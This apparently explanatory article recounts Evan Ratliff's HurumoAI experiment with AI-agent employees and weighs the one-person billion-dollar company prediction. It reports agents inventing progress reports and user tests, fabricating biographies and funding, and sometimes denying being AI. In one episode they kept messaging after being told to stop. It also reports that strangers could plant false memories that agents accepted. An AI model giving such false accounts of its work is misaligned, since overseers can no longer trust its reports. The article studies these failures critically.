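# Evan Ratliff's Wired essay on HurumoAI, a company staffed by AI agents

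## What is the essay, and what prediction did it test?

*All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* is an essay by the journalist Evan Ratliff that the technology magazine Wired published in November 2025. It is about HurumoAI, a real startup that Ratliff founded in the summer of 2025 with himself as the only human. His two cofounders and three other employees were AI agents, programs that run on the same kind of technology as ChatGPT but can also send email, make phone calls and do work on their own. Ratliff started the company to test a prediction, then popular in the AI industry, that AI would soon let one person run a billion-dollar company.

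Season two of *Shell Game*, Ratliff's podcast, tells the same story at greater length. It began in the same month as the essay and has eight episodes, according to the podcast's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Shell Game*. Journalists have mostly treated the two as one project. In Marketplace's radio interview of 4 December, *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025), Meghan McCarty Carino talked to Ratliff about the podcast season, and the programme referred listeners to the essay. The next day, the radio programme Radiolab played the season's first episode in *Shell Game* (2025). This account is based on Ratliff's interviews, the podcast and press reports, not on the text of the essay.

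### Ratliff and *Shell Game*

Ratliff had already cofounded a company with human colleagues, a media startup called Atavist. He told Rana el Kaliouby in Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?* that the early days, when a small group made something out of nothing, felt magical. But he found managing people hard, and once the company had taken venture capital there was "a clock on everything". When the founders sold the company, he left, went back to journalism and swore never to start another. He changed his mind at the beginning of 2025 because of talk about the "year of the agent" and the one-person unicorn, a startup with one person that is valued at a billion dollars before it goes public.

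Ratliff often reports by immersing himself in his subject and recording what happens. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he said he had long ignored AI as a subject because there was already so much hype around it, but in 2024 he began to wonder whether this approach would work on it. He cloned his voice, connected it to a chatbot and a phone line, and had it call his wife, who knew about the clone and started laughing at once. He found the recording very funny too, but it also gave him a strange feeling about the world that was coming.

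Season one of *Shell Game* grew out of that call. Ratliff had the clone talk to scammers and telemarketers, and later to friends and family. He also had two copies of it phone each other. Both copies' instructions included his children's names, so each would ask about the other's kids, get its own children's names in reply, and keep chatting about soccer and art. Neither ever remarked on the coincidence, which a human child would have noticed. For Ratliff, such calls showed something about how well these systems understand their situation, even when they talk fluently. Season two applies the same method to the workplace.

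### Language models, system prompts and agents

Both seasons rely on language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word (strictly the next "token", which may be only part of a word). A good enough predictor can do a wide range of tasks, since the next word may be a chess move or the answer to a sum. Developers then train the model further on example conversations, so that it predicts the replies of a helpful assistant. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, described the result to Ratliff as layers of pretence, in which a word predictor plays an AI assistant and the assistant plays whatever character someone asks for. Greenberg added that the lower layers start to show through in a long conversation.

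The character usually comes from a system prompt, the instructions that set an agent's role and rules before any conversation begins. If a company writes there that the model is a head of sales and must be polite to customers, the model will write as a polite head of sales. Ratliff thinks people underestimate how much this text matters. He told Greenberg that models respond to very small changes in it, so anyone who reads about an AI experiment without seeing the full prompt cannot know how much of the experiment is "a stage play". He had in mind experiments published by AI companies, including one in which Anthropic let a model run a vending machine. The same caution applies to HurumoAI, because Ratliff had prompted his agents to act as startup employees. He said that, as far as he could tell, they would keep talking like startup employees forever.

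An AI agent is a language model that has a goal, tools such as email or a web browser, and some freedom to act without step-by-step instructions. In the Scientific American interview *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff explains that a chatbot can answer questions about flights, but an agent with the destination, the dates and a credit card number can buy the ticket. Rachel Feltman, who introduces the interview, gives the longer example of making a website for a new bakery. Depending on its design, the agent might open an account with a web host, look up good marketing copy about croissants and generate pictures of happy customers before anyone checked on it.

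By 2025 companies were selling AI agents as staff. Ratliff saw launches of AI real estate agents and AI interior designers, very often with a human name and an implied gender. The technology doesn't require a persona, and Cursor, a popular coding tool, has none. Ratliff's explanation is that vendors want a client's employees to find the product relatable and warm, and a name helps. Investors liked the idea of AI staff too. El Kaliouby, who funds startups, told Ratliff that one of her investment theses is an AI coworker that a company can bring in to do work from end to end. A mid-2025 article in Fast Company Middle East carried the same pitch in connection with Anthropic's products: AI models "can now function like an entry-level worker".

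Actual use lagged behind. In a 2025 McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people, 62 per cent said their companies were at least experimenting with agents, according to Scientific American. But *The Neurological Edge* (2026), an article in the business magazine SUCCESS, cites a Deloitte finding that 30 per cent of organisations were exploring such systems and only 11 per cent had them in production.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

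The boldest version of the sales pitch did away with human staff altogether. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described it in an interview with Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian, which Confino (2024) reported for Fortune on 4 February 2024 in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* Altman said that he and some friends who run tech companies had a group chat with a "betting pool" on the first year in which a one-person billion-dollar company would exist, something that "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". He named no year in the words that Confino quotes. Confino places the interview at "a September conference", so Altman probably said this in 2023. Some reports on Ratliff's essay wrongly date the remark to 2025.

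In May 2025, at the end of the keynote at Anthropic's first developer conference, chief product officer Mike Krieger asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, when there would be "the first billion dollar company with one human employee". Amodei answered "2026", but gave no reasons or odds on stage. Krieger agreed and went on to ask what advice he had for developers. The best source for the exchange is a machine transcript, Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*.

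The odds come from a different source, the magazine SUCCESS. It reports that Amodei was 70 to 80 per cent confident in his answer and expected the company to be in a line of business without much "human-institution-centric stuff". But SUCCESS was writing eleven months after the event, and it says a reporter asked the question, whereas the transcript shows Krieger asking it. Amodei may also have spoken to a reporter that day, or the story may have changed in the retelling, so only the year is well attested. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that Amodei stood by the year when he repeated the prediction in May 2026, and that he added that two-person companies had already passed a billion dollars in valuation.

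The billion dollars is a valuation, meaning what investors or a buyer think the company is worth, and a company can have one without much revenue. "One person" can also be read loosely. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, expected that some claimants would qualify on a technicality, by paying contractors for the design and coding that neither they nor the AI could do. He would put an asterisk next to their names. A few minutes before he gave his answer, Amodei described a near future in which a developer manages "a fleet of agents" and stays involved to check quality and get the details right. A company like that still needs a lot of work from a human, so it is quite different from one that runs itself.

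The slogan combines three claims: that agents can do a company's tasks, that they can fill its jobs, and that the resulting company can be worth a billion dollars. People who argue about the slogan often shift between these claims, but whether one is true doesn't settle whether the others are.

The easiest part of the prediction to believe was that AI could do the tasks. James Currier, a partner at the venture capital firm NFX, told Confino in 2024 that the technology did not need to get any better and that founders only had to work out how to use it. Startups were already selling AI tools for marketing, legal work and code. But Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI systems, doubted that founders would hand over everything the tools could do. He gave the example of a long contract with a major client, where one mistake could be a disaster for a startup.

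Filling a job requires more than completing a task. Ratliff gave el Kaliouby the example of a spreadsheet. Anyone in a company might use an agent to make one, but making an agent responsible for it week after week is different. Whoever has that responsibility must remember what colleagues agreed, notice when the numbers look odd and know when to leave things alone, and no list of skills quite covers that. After the experiment, Ratliff said that jobs involve "an ongoing awareness of the world". Sutera had made a similar but narrower point, that an AI program could not close a sale with a major client or show good enough taste in choosing a design.

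The billion-dollar part of the prediction depends on whether the company has a hit product, which is separate from whether agents can do its jobs. Instagram, co-founded by Krieger, who put the question to Amodei, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder, Markus Frind, as the only employee, although it had about 75 by the time he sold it for $575 million in 2015. Neither company had AI agents on its staff, but both made consumer software, which a small team can build once and then offer to millions of people. So a one-person company could reach a billion dollars through a hit product even if its agents did no real jobs, and having competent agents in every post wouldn't guarantee a product that people want.

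### How Ratliff set up the test

Ratliff tested the middle claim, the one about jobs. He knew that this was not the most likely route to a unicorn, and told el Kaliouby that the natural candidate was a programmer with a set of agents that mostly write code. He instead gave agents the jobs that people hold in a startup, including cofounder, to see whether the products could do what their makers promised and what working with them would feel like. He told Scientific American that he was not recommending the arrangement. Wired, announcing an interview with him on its own podcast, wrote more playfully that he had decided "to try to become that unicorn himself".

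Ratliff chose to have cofounders partly because he had had two at Atavist. He said that founding a company is lonely, and he wondered what it would be like to bounce ideas off agents about the company's name or logo. Currier had cited loneliness in arguing against the one-person unicorn. He told Confino that people who build alone get lonely and make bad decisions, so he expected three-person unicorns instead. If an agent could be a real cofounder, Currier's objection would be much weaker.

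Ratliff began work on the company in June 2025, with technical help from Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher. Two of the five agents were cofounders: Kyle Law, the chief executive, and Megan Flores, the head of sales and marketing. Jennifer was head of human resources and "Chief Happiness Officer", and a fourth agent was both chief technology officer and chief product officer. Ratliff added the fifth, Tyler, because he liked a Southern voice he had found at ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech. Tyler had little to do because the company had no product to sell. Ratliff wanted a product that agents might know about, and the result was Sloth Surf, a web app that sends an agent to browse the internet for a user who is tempted to procrastinate.

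Ratliff gave the agents names, voices and faces because the vendors were doing so, and he found the choices uncomfortable. A name usually implied a gender, and a video avatar had to look like somebody. Any mix of ethnicities would reflect on him, especially because the agents were in some ways like servants, whom he could order to do anything. "It's a trap in every direction," he told el Kaliouby, and part of his plan was to make the choices anyway and see what happened.

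## How were the agents built, and why did they invent work and fail to stop?

Ratliff's first agents could only talk on the phone. He made Kyle Law with Retell AI, a service for building call-centre agents, and picked a voice from ElevenLabs. Kyle's system prompt was very short. In Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), Ratliff sums it up as describing a serial entrepreneur who loves to rise and grind. Megan Flores's prompt included only two details about her past, a technical background and a reputation in sales and marketing.

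A voice agent like Kyle turns the caller's speech into text, sends the text to a language model and turns the model's reply back into speech. Because the model received only the text, Kyle could not tell Ratliff's words from Megan's on a three-way call. Ratliff partly fixed this by making everyone give their name before each remark, as can be heard in Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025).

A bigger obstacle was that the phone platform kept nothing from one call to the next, which does little harm in telemarketing. Soon after the founders settled on the name HurumoAI, Ratliff asked Megan whether she was still happy with it, and she answered that DataSync now seemed too generic. When he corrected her, she blamed a "brain freeze". Ratliff could paste the transcript of each call into a file for the agent to consult, but this became too much work as the calls multiplied. Kyle also had no tool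 for making documents, so the short market report with charts that he promised never arrived.

### The system on Lindy

Ratliff needed help from Bohacek, the Stanford student, to build anything better. Bohacek had written to him after season one of Shell Game to offer it. They connected several services around Lindy, a platform for building AI agents. They gave each agent its own email, Slack and phone accounts and a Google document to serve as its memory, and added video avatars later. Bohacek did so much of the work that Ratliff says in Shell Game that the company had really become a two-human startup.

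A trigger is an event, such as an email, a Slack message or a calendar alert, that sets an agent to work. When an email reached Kyle, for example, the system went through these steps:

1. The email triggered the agent.
2. A prompt told the language model to work out whether the email needed a response. If it didn't, the agent stopped.
3. If it did, the agent searched Kyle's memory document for anything relevant.
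4. The agent carried out the request with whatever tools Ratliff had given it, for instance by searching the web, filling in a spreadsheet or checking the calendar.
5. It sent a reply.
6. It added a summary of the whole exchange to the memory document.

Different models can handle different steps. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that by early 2026, an old, cheap Gemini model might decide whether an email needed a reply, and a recent Claude model would write it.

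The agents did nothing without a trigger, so Ratliff had to set up calendar alerts and other triggers to keep them busy. Even a phone call that seemed spontaneous presumably had a trigger. At the start, neither Ratliff nor Bohacek knew how much the agents would do unprompted, and they thought the agents might build the whole company in a week, or even in five minutes.

### How an invention became a memory

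The memory document preserved and reinforced Kyle's invented biography. On an early call, Ratliff asked him to say a little more about himself. The prompt gave no education or career, so the model made up that Kyle had gone to Stanford and worked at two startups, one of them in financial technology. These details went into the memory document. In later conversations, Kyle consulted the document and told anyone who asked that he had gone to Stanford. Those conversations went into the document as well, so each repetition added support for the claim.

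The same thing happened to Kyle's character. Ratliff had written a love of hard work into Kyle's prompt, but every time Kyle mentioned working through a weekend, the file gained another line about it. Ratliff began to regret the original wording.

In Shell Game's *This is Law* (2025), Ratliff tried out many voices for Kyle, and for each one he erased a large part of the agent's memory and ran a short interview. In two of the interviews Kyle said that the name Hurumo came from Japanese, and in another that it came from Swahili. Ratliff had taken it from a fan-made dictionary of Tolkien's languages, where it is the Elvish word for "impostor". Kyle also described meeting Megan at an AI conference in San Francisco and said that the company had raised about $1.2 million, when it had raised nothing. So the model would readily make up a new story when it had no record to draw on, and the memory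 document made one story permanent unless Ratliff corrected it.

Correcting it became a regular chore. Ratliff thought Kyle's file had reached about 300 pages, although he hadn't checked for a while. Greenberg pointed out that so much text probably wouldn't fit into the prompt at once, so the agent must be reading parts of it. Ratliff agreed but didn't know which parts, or even whether the agent started from the top or the bottom. Bohacek found it difficult to force the agents to use particular passages. Kyle occasionally denied being an AI, although his file said he was one.

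Ratliff thinks an organised database would have worked better than one long chronological document. But in Shell Game's *Launch* (2026), Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, tells him that many of Lindy's own internal agents also keep their memories in a Google document.

Strangers could also plant false memories. According to Ratliff, if someone wrote to Kyle and mentioned a trip they had supposedly taken together, the agent would agree, add details of its own and then treat the writer as a friend, and the friendship would be recorded in the file. This is a security problem because the agents also tended to give company information to anyone who asked, and Ratliff had to forbid it in their prompts.

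### The invented progress reports

The agents' false reports about the company's work were more serious than the false degree, which did little harm. The main offender was Ash Roy, the agent serving as chief technology officer and head of product. In *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, Tangermann quotes Ratliff as writing that "it was all made up" about the agents' early plans for development, user testing and marketing. Ratliff told Ash that he only wanted to hear about things that were real. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, writes that Ash once reported in detail a 40 per cent improvement in mobile performance when no development had taken place. Ratliff also recalls an agent phoning him with the results of tests on 200 users, none of whom existed. He said he hadn't yelled at an adult in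 many years but yelled at the agents several times in six months.

Ratliff later told Scientific American that about 10 per cent of what the agents told him was completely made up. This was an impression, and he did not describe a count behind it. Even if the figure is right, he could not rely on the other 90 per cent, because nothing in a report showed whether it was made up. Rock-Torcivia writes that Ratliff had to keep checking whether work was real, so being the only human executive made more work for him.

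Ratliff calls the behaviour confabulation, a term he takes from research on people with brain damage. Someone who can't remember breakfast may say they had eggs, because eggs are a common breakfast, and believe it. He thinks language models do this all the time, filling gaps in what they know with something plausible. Greenberg suggested that training might encourage this, because developers ask people to rate a model's answers, and a rater who doesn't know the right answer will probably prefer a convincing wrong one to "I don't know". Ratliff agreed and blamed the raters. He added that newer models admit ignorance somewhat more often, and that the system prompt makes a difference.

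*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this, arguing that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance. A model with a one-in-four chance of being right therefore scores a quarter of a point on average by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know. The paper emphasizes how tests are scored, whereas Ratliff and Greenberg stressed human raters' preferences, but both would push a model in the same direction.

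But that research is about questions that have a right answer, and not all of the HurumoAI agents' made-up claims fit. The question of Kyle's education had no right answer. Ratliff had told the model to play an entrepreneur and then asked about the entrepreneur's past, so he had arguably asked it to invent one. Ash's reports fit better. The model could have truthfully said that there was no record of any user testing, but it gave a plausible made-up answer instead.

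Ratliff's setup caused some of the trouble. Kyle had promised the missing market report without any means of delivering it, and the short prompt didn't list what the model could not do. Another possible cause is temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's output is. Raising it gives more varied ideas but also more errors. Ratliff raised it from 0.85 to 1.5 to liven up a brainstorming meeting, got gibberish, and settled on about 1.1. But he doesn't connect the temperature setting with Ash's reports, and the agents had been making things up since their first phone calls.

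### The offsite

One Monday in June, in a Slack channel for small talk, Ratliff asked the agents what they had done at the weekend. Tyler, the junior sales associate, described a hike on Mount Tamalpais, near San Francisco, and Ash described one at Point Reyes. Nobody had told them that the company was in California. As the hiking talk continued, Megan wrote almost the same message as Tyler, which often happened when two agents used the same model at the same temperature. Ratliff joked that it sounded like an offsite in the making, a company trip for planning and socialising.

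The agents took this as a task. They proposed a poll on dates, a document comparing routes by difficulty, and code reviews at scenic overlooks. Ratliff asked Kyle for a spreadsheet of the options, hoping that a specific task would quiet the channel, but he had forgotten to give the agents the ability to make one. He then logged off to work, and when he came back two hours later, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages, some several paragraphs long.

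His attempts to stop them made it worse. Any incoming message was a trigger, so a message asking the agents to drop the subject set them off again. Some of them noted that the administrator had asked for quiet and then carried on about logistics. They fell silent only when they had used up the $30 of credits in the Lindy account. (Rock-Torcivia writes that Ratliff shut them down, but in his own telling the empty account did it.)

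Suppose five agents in such a thread each answer every message from anyone else. One message from a human brings 5 replies. The four other agents answer each of those, so the next round has 20 messages and the one after that has 80. The thread will die out by itself only if each message draws fewer than one reply on average, so each of the four agents who receive it has to stay silent more than three times out of four. A limit of two messages per agent is much cruder, but it caps the thread at 10 agent messages whatever anyone writes.

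The real agents did not answer every message; at the rate in the illustration, they would have passed 400 messages in the fourth round. Their instructions allowed them to do nothing, as in step 2 of the email example, but they seldom chose to. They spent credits on polite replies to spam and product announcements, and sometimes answered their own messages. Ratliff and Greenberg both attribute this to the helpful assistant underneath the character. An assistant's job is to respond, and an office chat contains few signs that no response is wanted.

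To curb this, Ratliff wrote limits into the prompts, such as an instruction to weigh in on a conversation only once or twice. For meetings, Bohacek wrote a small program that let Ratliff choose the topic, the participants and the number of turns. It loaded the participants' memory documents, made them speak one at a time, and added a summary to each document afterwards. Ratliff could also tell them to reach a conclusion before their turns ran out. A ten-minute meeting of four agents with eight turns cost 40 cents, and the agents used some of those turns to compliment each other's ideas. After about a dozen meetings they had a usable idea for a logo, a chameleon inside a human brain.

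With these limits, Ratliff usually decided when a conversation was over. In January 2026 he went back to the same Slack channel and asked the agents for their favourite hikes. They answered and the thread ended. He took this as a sign of how far they had come, though it may only mean that the limits were working.

Such limits also have to be written in advance, and Ratliff found that he could not foresee every case. He and Greenberg compared the problem to self-driving cars, which had to handle many rare events on the road. Companies spent billions of dollars on that one task, but nobody had made a comparable effort to train a model to be a head of human resources, so any unusual situation could lead the agents to make mistakes.

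### Julia

Ratliff also wanted to see what would happen when another human joined the company. He and most of the press call the new recruit, Julia, an intern, while the podcast's episode list describes her as a social media contractor. A video avatar interviewed the candidates, who all knew from the start that the staff were AI agents. Ratliff says Julia was enthusiastic about working with them.

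Megan was Julia's supervisor. The agents would give Julia a task and later have no memory of it, so they could not ask how it was going or judge whether the result was good enough. The design of their memory can explain both why they forgot these tasks and why an invented degree could survive for months. The agents read only parts of a very long file. Kyle's background came up often and filled much of the file, whereas a task that an agent had mentioned once might take up a single line. The agents also needed a trigger before they would check on Julia's work, which probably made things worse.

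Rock-Torcivia reports that Jennifer, the head of human resources, once sent Julia 11 Slack messages in a minute, repeatedly asking what was up or how the work was going. Megan eventually fired Julia by voicemail, then messaged her on Slack as if Julia still worked there. Even so, Julia said she felt less judged by the agents than she would by human colleagues, and more comfortable sharing ideas with them.

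In Shell Game, Bohacek traces the agents' trouble with Julia to three weaknesses. First, the models have almost no sense of time and struggle even with "yesterday" and "the day before". Second, they do not learn from experience, because nothing that happens to an agent changes the underlying model. Ratliff compares the memory document to a journal that someone who cannot form memories must leaf through before every conversation. Third, Bohacek doubts that the models have any stable sense of self beneath the characters they play.

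Bohacek also suspected that Julia had noticed these weaknesses and was "just playing us", though he said it is hard to know what someone intended. Even if he was right, that would not explain the forgotten tasks, because a supervisor with no record of an assignment can't follow it up, however hard the intern works.

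## Does the experiment count against the one-person billion-dollar company?

HurumoAI is fair evidence that the agents of 2025 could not fill a startup's jobs. It is much weaker evidence about whether one person can build a billion-dollar company with AI, because such a company may not need agents in those jobs.

Tangermann presents the essay as a reply to Altman's prediction and concludes that agents have a long way to go before they can replace human workers wholesale. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

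1. AI leaders and vendors promised agents that could run a company with hardly any humans.
2. Ratliff gave agents a startup's jobs, and they made up work, forgot what they had agreed and needed constant direction.
3. So the promise was ahead of the agents that a customer could get in 2025.

This conclusion is about one year's products, and it is fairly well supported. Tangermann's "long way to go" is a forecast, and it follows from Ratliff's experience only if the agents' faults would be slow to fix.

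### What the agents got done

Sloth Surf is a working app. Someone about to watch YouTube videos on a subject enters the subject, and an agent goes through the videos and emails a summary. The summary links to the videos, so the user can still watch them, which Ratliff admits is a flaw. Tangermann reports that the agents had a working prototype after three months of programming, but that it was unclear how much input they had needed from Ratliff. In February 2026 Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that thousands of people used the app and that he had not written any of its code. His statement about the code only partly answers how much input the agents needed, because a person who writes no code can still spend months telling agents what to build.

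The agents were also good at finding investors to contact. They made a pitch deck, which Ratliff didn't change because he wanted them to be responsible for it. He asked Kyle to collect the names of venture capitalists who had invested in AI and send each of them a targeted email. From that one instruction, Kyle could search the web, fill a spreadsheet with hundreds of investors and send the emails in about 15 minutes. Some investors wrote back to ask where their addresses had come from. Other addresses were wrong, but Ratliff thought a human assistant would have had bounced emails too.

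The agents were bad at sorting product suggestions from the public. An agent that could build what a stranger suggested would start building it without considering whether it was a good idea for the company. Ratliff said that delegating tasks like this, which need continuing thought or learning, took more of his time than doing them himself.

Part of the difference is that some mistakes are easy to notice. As Ratliff pointed out, code either runs or it doesn't. An email to a wrong address bounces. A poor product idea gives no such signal, so someone has to know what the company is trying to do to reject it. This may also be why Ratliff saw agents improve so unevenly. By February 2026 he found them incredibly powerful for building software but saw no fundamental change in them as employees.

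None of this had brought in investment by spring 2026. Ratliff told Scientific American that Kyle was still pitching and had had "some good conversations". But the lack of investment is weak evidence against the agents, because Sloth Surf was partly a joke and a human team might have failed to raise money for it too. Ratliff also said that plenty of AI startups had made no money.

### How much one startup can show

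HurumoAI was a single company built mostly on one platform, with prompts that Ratliff wrote for a show, so his own warning about experiments with unseen prompts applies to it. Listeners know roughly what he told Kyle and Megan to be, but they can't tell how the same models would have behaved with a dull, careful prompt and better memory.

The software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. *Era by Eon* (2026), a small test of how well agents find hidden knowledge in a business, ran the same models in two agent programs. On 27 questions that required computation, GPT-6 Astra got 24 right in one program and only 8 in the other. *Era by Eon* attributes the gap to the use of code. Because software can make such a large difference, one set of agents on Lindy cannot show the limit of what the models could do, even in 2025.

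Giving the agents office jobs may also have been the wrong design. In February 2026 Greenberg asked how close anyone was to a real business built almost entirely by agents. Ratliff, who says he tries not to predict anything, saw no reason why it wouldn't be "months away" for someone with the right idea. He expected that person to be a programmer directing a group of coding agents, perhaps with one or two human partners, and without a head of HR or most of the other roles at HurumoAI. He had set up his own agents as if they were joining a larger company and had to deal with everyone else there. Without colleagues, he said, the remaining work is building something and finding users for it.

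Many of HurumoAI's worst problems would disappear without the simulated office. Agents would not plan an offsite or forget what they had asked an intern to do. They could still invent progress reports, but a programmer can check a claim about the code by running it.

Even so, giving agents names and jobs doesn't always end in chaos. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers with more than 100,000 users, and says she is its only full-time human employee. She has nine agents, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). Sam answers sales enquiries, and Polly manages her calendar. These are narrow, recurring tasks, more like Kyle's investor emails than his job as chief executive.

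### Broader tests of agents

Tangermann supports Ratliff's story with a Carnegie Mellon University finding that even the best agents failed at 70 per cent of office tasks. The finding comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company with its own internal websites. Its 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration, according to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025). An agent may have to message simulated colleagues, which are also language models, for information it needs. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) explains that a script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

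The best agent completed 30 per cent of the tasks on its own. It could do many of the simpler ones, but not yet the long and difficult ones. The 70 per cent that Tangermann cites can therefore include tasks that an agent partly completed. The benchmark also leaves out much of what went wrong at HurumoAI, because it scores each task separately. An agent could complete every task and still forget a week later what it had asked a colleague to do.

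Those scores are now out of date. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams, but they still have blind spots. In the main part of *Era by Eon*, published in September 2026, 12 agents each answered eight questions three times. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 18 of its 24 runs in the better of the two programs. It got the same two questions wrong all three times, so asking again would not have helped. The 12 agents got one of those questions, about a signed proposal, right only once in 36 attempts.

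Better models don't automatically make a better team, either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that behave safely alone can behave less safely together. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

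The study is about safety, so it does not measure whether a team of agents can run a business. But its results make HurumoAI seem less unusual. Ratliff's agents had plenty of group chat, yet he still had to challenge Ash's invented reports himself. The study also suggests that part of the trouble comes from how people organise agents, which a founder can change without waiting for a better model.

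Project Vend, Anthropic's vending machine experiment, is closer to Ratliff's in spirit, but his objection about unseen prompts makes it hard to check his results against it.

### Medvi

The best-known candidate for the one-person billion-dollar company is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and it opened in September 2024. The New York Times profiled the company in April 2026, in an article The Star reprinted as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)*. Medvi, whose accounts the Times saw, had sales of $401 million in 2025 and a net profit margin of 16.2 per cent. Altman wrote in an email that he appeared to have won the bet with his friends and "would like to meet the guy" who had done it.

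Medvi doesn't quite fit the slogan, as the profile acknowledges. Gallagher employs his brother Elliot and has two engineers on contract. The company has raised no outside money, so it has no official valuation, and the $1.8 billion is its projected 2026 sales. A billion-dollar valuation would be about 15 times its 2025 profit of $65 million. That is not an absurd price for a company growing so fast, but an investor or buyer would have to be willing to pay it.

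Most of the people behind Medvi work for other companies. Two telehealth platforms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provide the doctors and pharmacies and handle shipping and compliance. Outside firms do the legal work and accounting, and media agencies help buy the advertising. About $336 million of Medvi's 2025 sales went on costs, the largest of which were the platforms' fees and marketing. The profile compares Medvi with its rival Hims & Hers, which has 2,442 employees and revenue of $2.4 billion. But Medvi's headcount leaves out everyone who works for its suppliers, so the comparison exaggerates what AI has replaced, and Sutera would presumably count Medvi only with a qualification.

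Medvi's AI made some of the same mistakes as Ratliff's agents. Its customer service chatbot invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told people that the company sold hair-loss drugs when it didn't. When customers wanted a human, it transferred them to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before the telehealth platforms took over that work. Medvi still grew. An invented price costs a company a little money on one sale, so it does less harm than invented user testing, which can mislead the company about its whole product.

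Critics object to how Medvi found its customers. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* argues that the company owes its success to deceptive marketing, which AI made faster and cheaper to produce. Its early website used other people's before-and-after photos with the faces changed, as Gallagher has acknowledged. At least one doctor listed on the site said he had no association with the company and asked to be removed, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. Techdirt adds that more than 5,000 Medvi advertisements were running on Meta's platforms in April 2026, many under the names of doctors who do not seem to exist, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore".

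The company also had legal trouble that the profile left out. About six weeks before the profile appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration warned Medvi that its marketing falsely implied the agency had approved its drugs. Gallagher says the letter was about an affiliate with a nearly identical name, but Techdirt notes that it is addressed to his company. In March 2026 a class action accused Medvi of using affiliates to send more than 100,000 deceptive spam emails a year. Medvi told Mediaweek (*AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*) that it now prohibits advertisements with AI-generated doctors, and Gallagher said he had corrected course at each stage.

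Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* argues that fake patients and doctors are not the kind of AI that a story about efficiency and replacing employees depends on. That seems right, but Gallagher also used AI to write his software and answer customers, and the sales were real. Medvi shows that one person with AI tools can direct a very large business if other companies do the regulated work, but it is poor evidence that agents can do that work themselves.

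### One-person companies in 2026

Smaller one-person companies are easier to find. The payments company Stripe runs Atlas, a service for setting up companies, and Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that 63 per cent of the corporations formed through it so far in the second quarter of 2026 had a single founder. These founders may well have employees, however. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025), which draws on a different set of US startups, puts the share of startups with a single founder at 36.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, up from 23.7 per cent in 2019. It also reports that solo founders tend to hire their first employee sooner than other founders.

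Among solo founders who used Atlas, median revenue in the first six months was 23 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top decile was 19 per cent higher. A founder at the top decile now has 61 times the median founder's revenue in those months, up from 34 times four years ago. After two years, top-decile startups with several founders had 53 per cent more revenue than top-decile solo startups, although the gap nearly disappeared among the very best companies that had taken no outside funding.

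Among businesses that one person runs alone, Stripe counts more than twice as many with over $1 million in revenue in 2025 as in 2023, and nearly three times as many with over $10 million. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026), in *The age of the solopreneur*, argue that AI is filling gaps that used to require hiring. They admit that Stripe can't tell at sign-up whether a business has employees, and International Business Times notes that Stripe doesn't credit AI with all of the growth.

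Official statistics on solo businesses are hard to compare over time. Until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and reclassified it even if the owner claimed to work alone. The bureau then raised its revenue thresholds, and the number of high-earning solo businesses jumped. Fortune (2026) cites a more recent count of 29.8 million businesses without employees, with total revenue of about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $57,000 each.

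A newer candidate is Ben Broca, who founded a company in December 2025 that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. Within months it had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in revenue in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026). Broca has raised $30 million from investors and has no employees. AI tools help him write code and handle email, customer questions and refunds. His company is close to what Ratliff had in mind in February, though its projected revenue is far below Medvi's $401 million.

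At first, Broca lost money on many customers because he had to pay Anthropic each time Claude handled their requests. He has since switched to free Chinese models. Another solo founder in the same report, Troy Johnston, makes about $3,000 a month from an app for credit card benefits and worries that anyone could copy it with the same tools. This matters for a billion-dollar valuation because investors will not pay much for a product that is easy to copy. Ratliff thinks that many startups built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could disappear in a day if either company launched the same product. OpenAI already has a product, rather like Sloth Surf, in which agents research a user's chosen topics and send a newsletter each morning.

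## How was the essay received, and what did Ratliff say when questioned?

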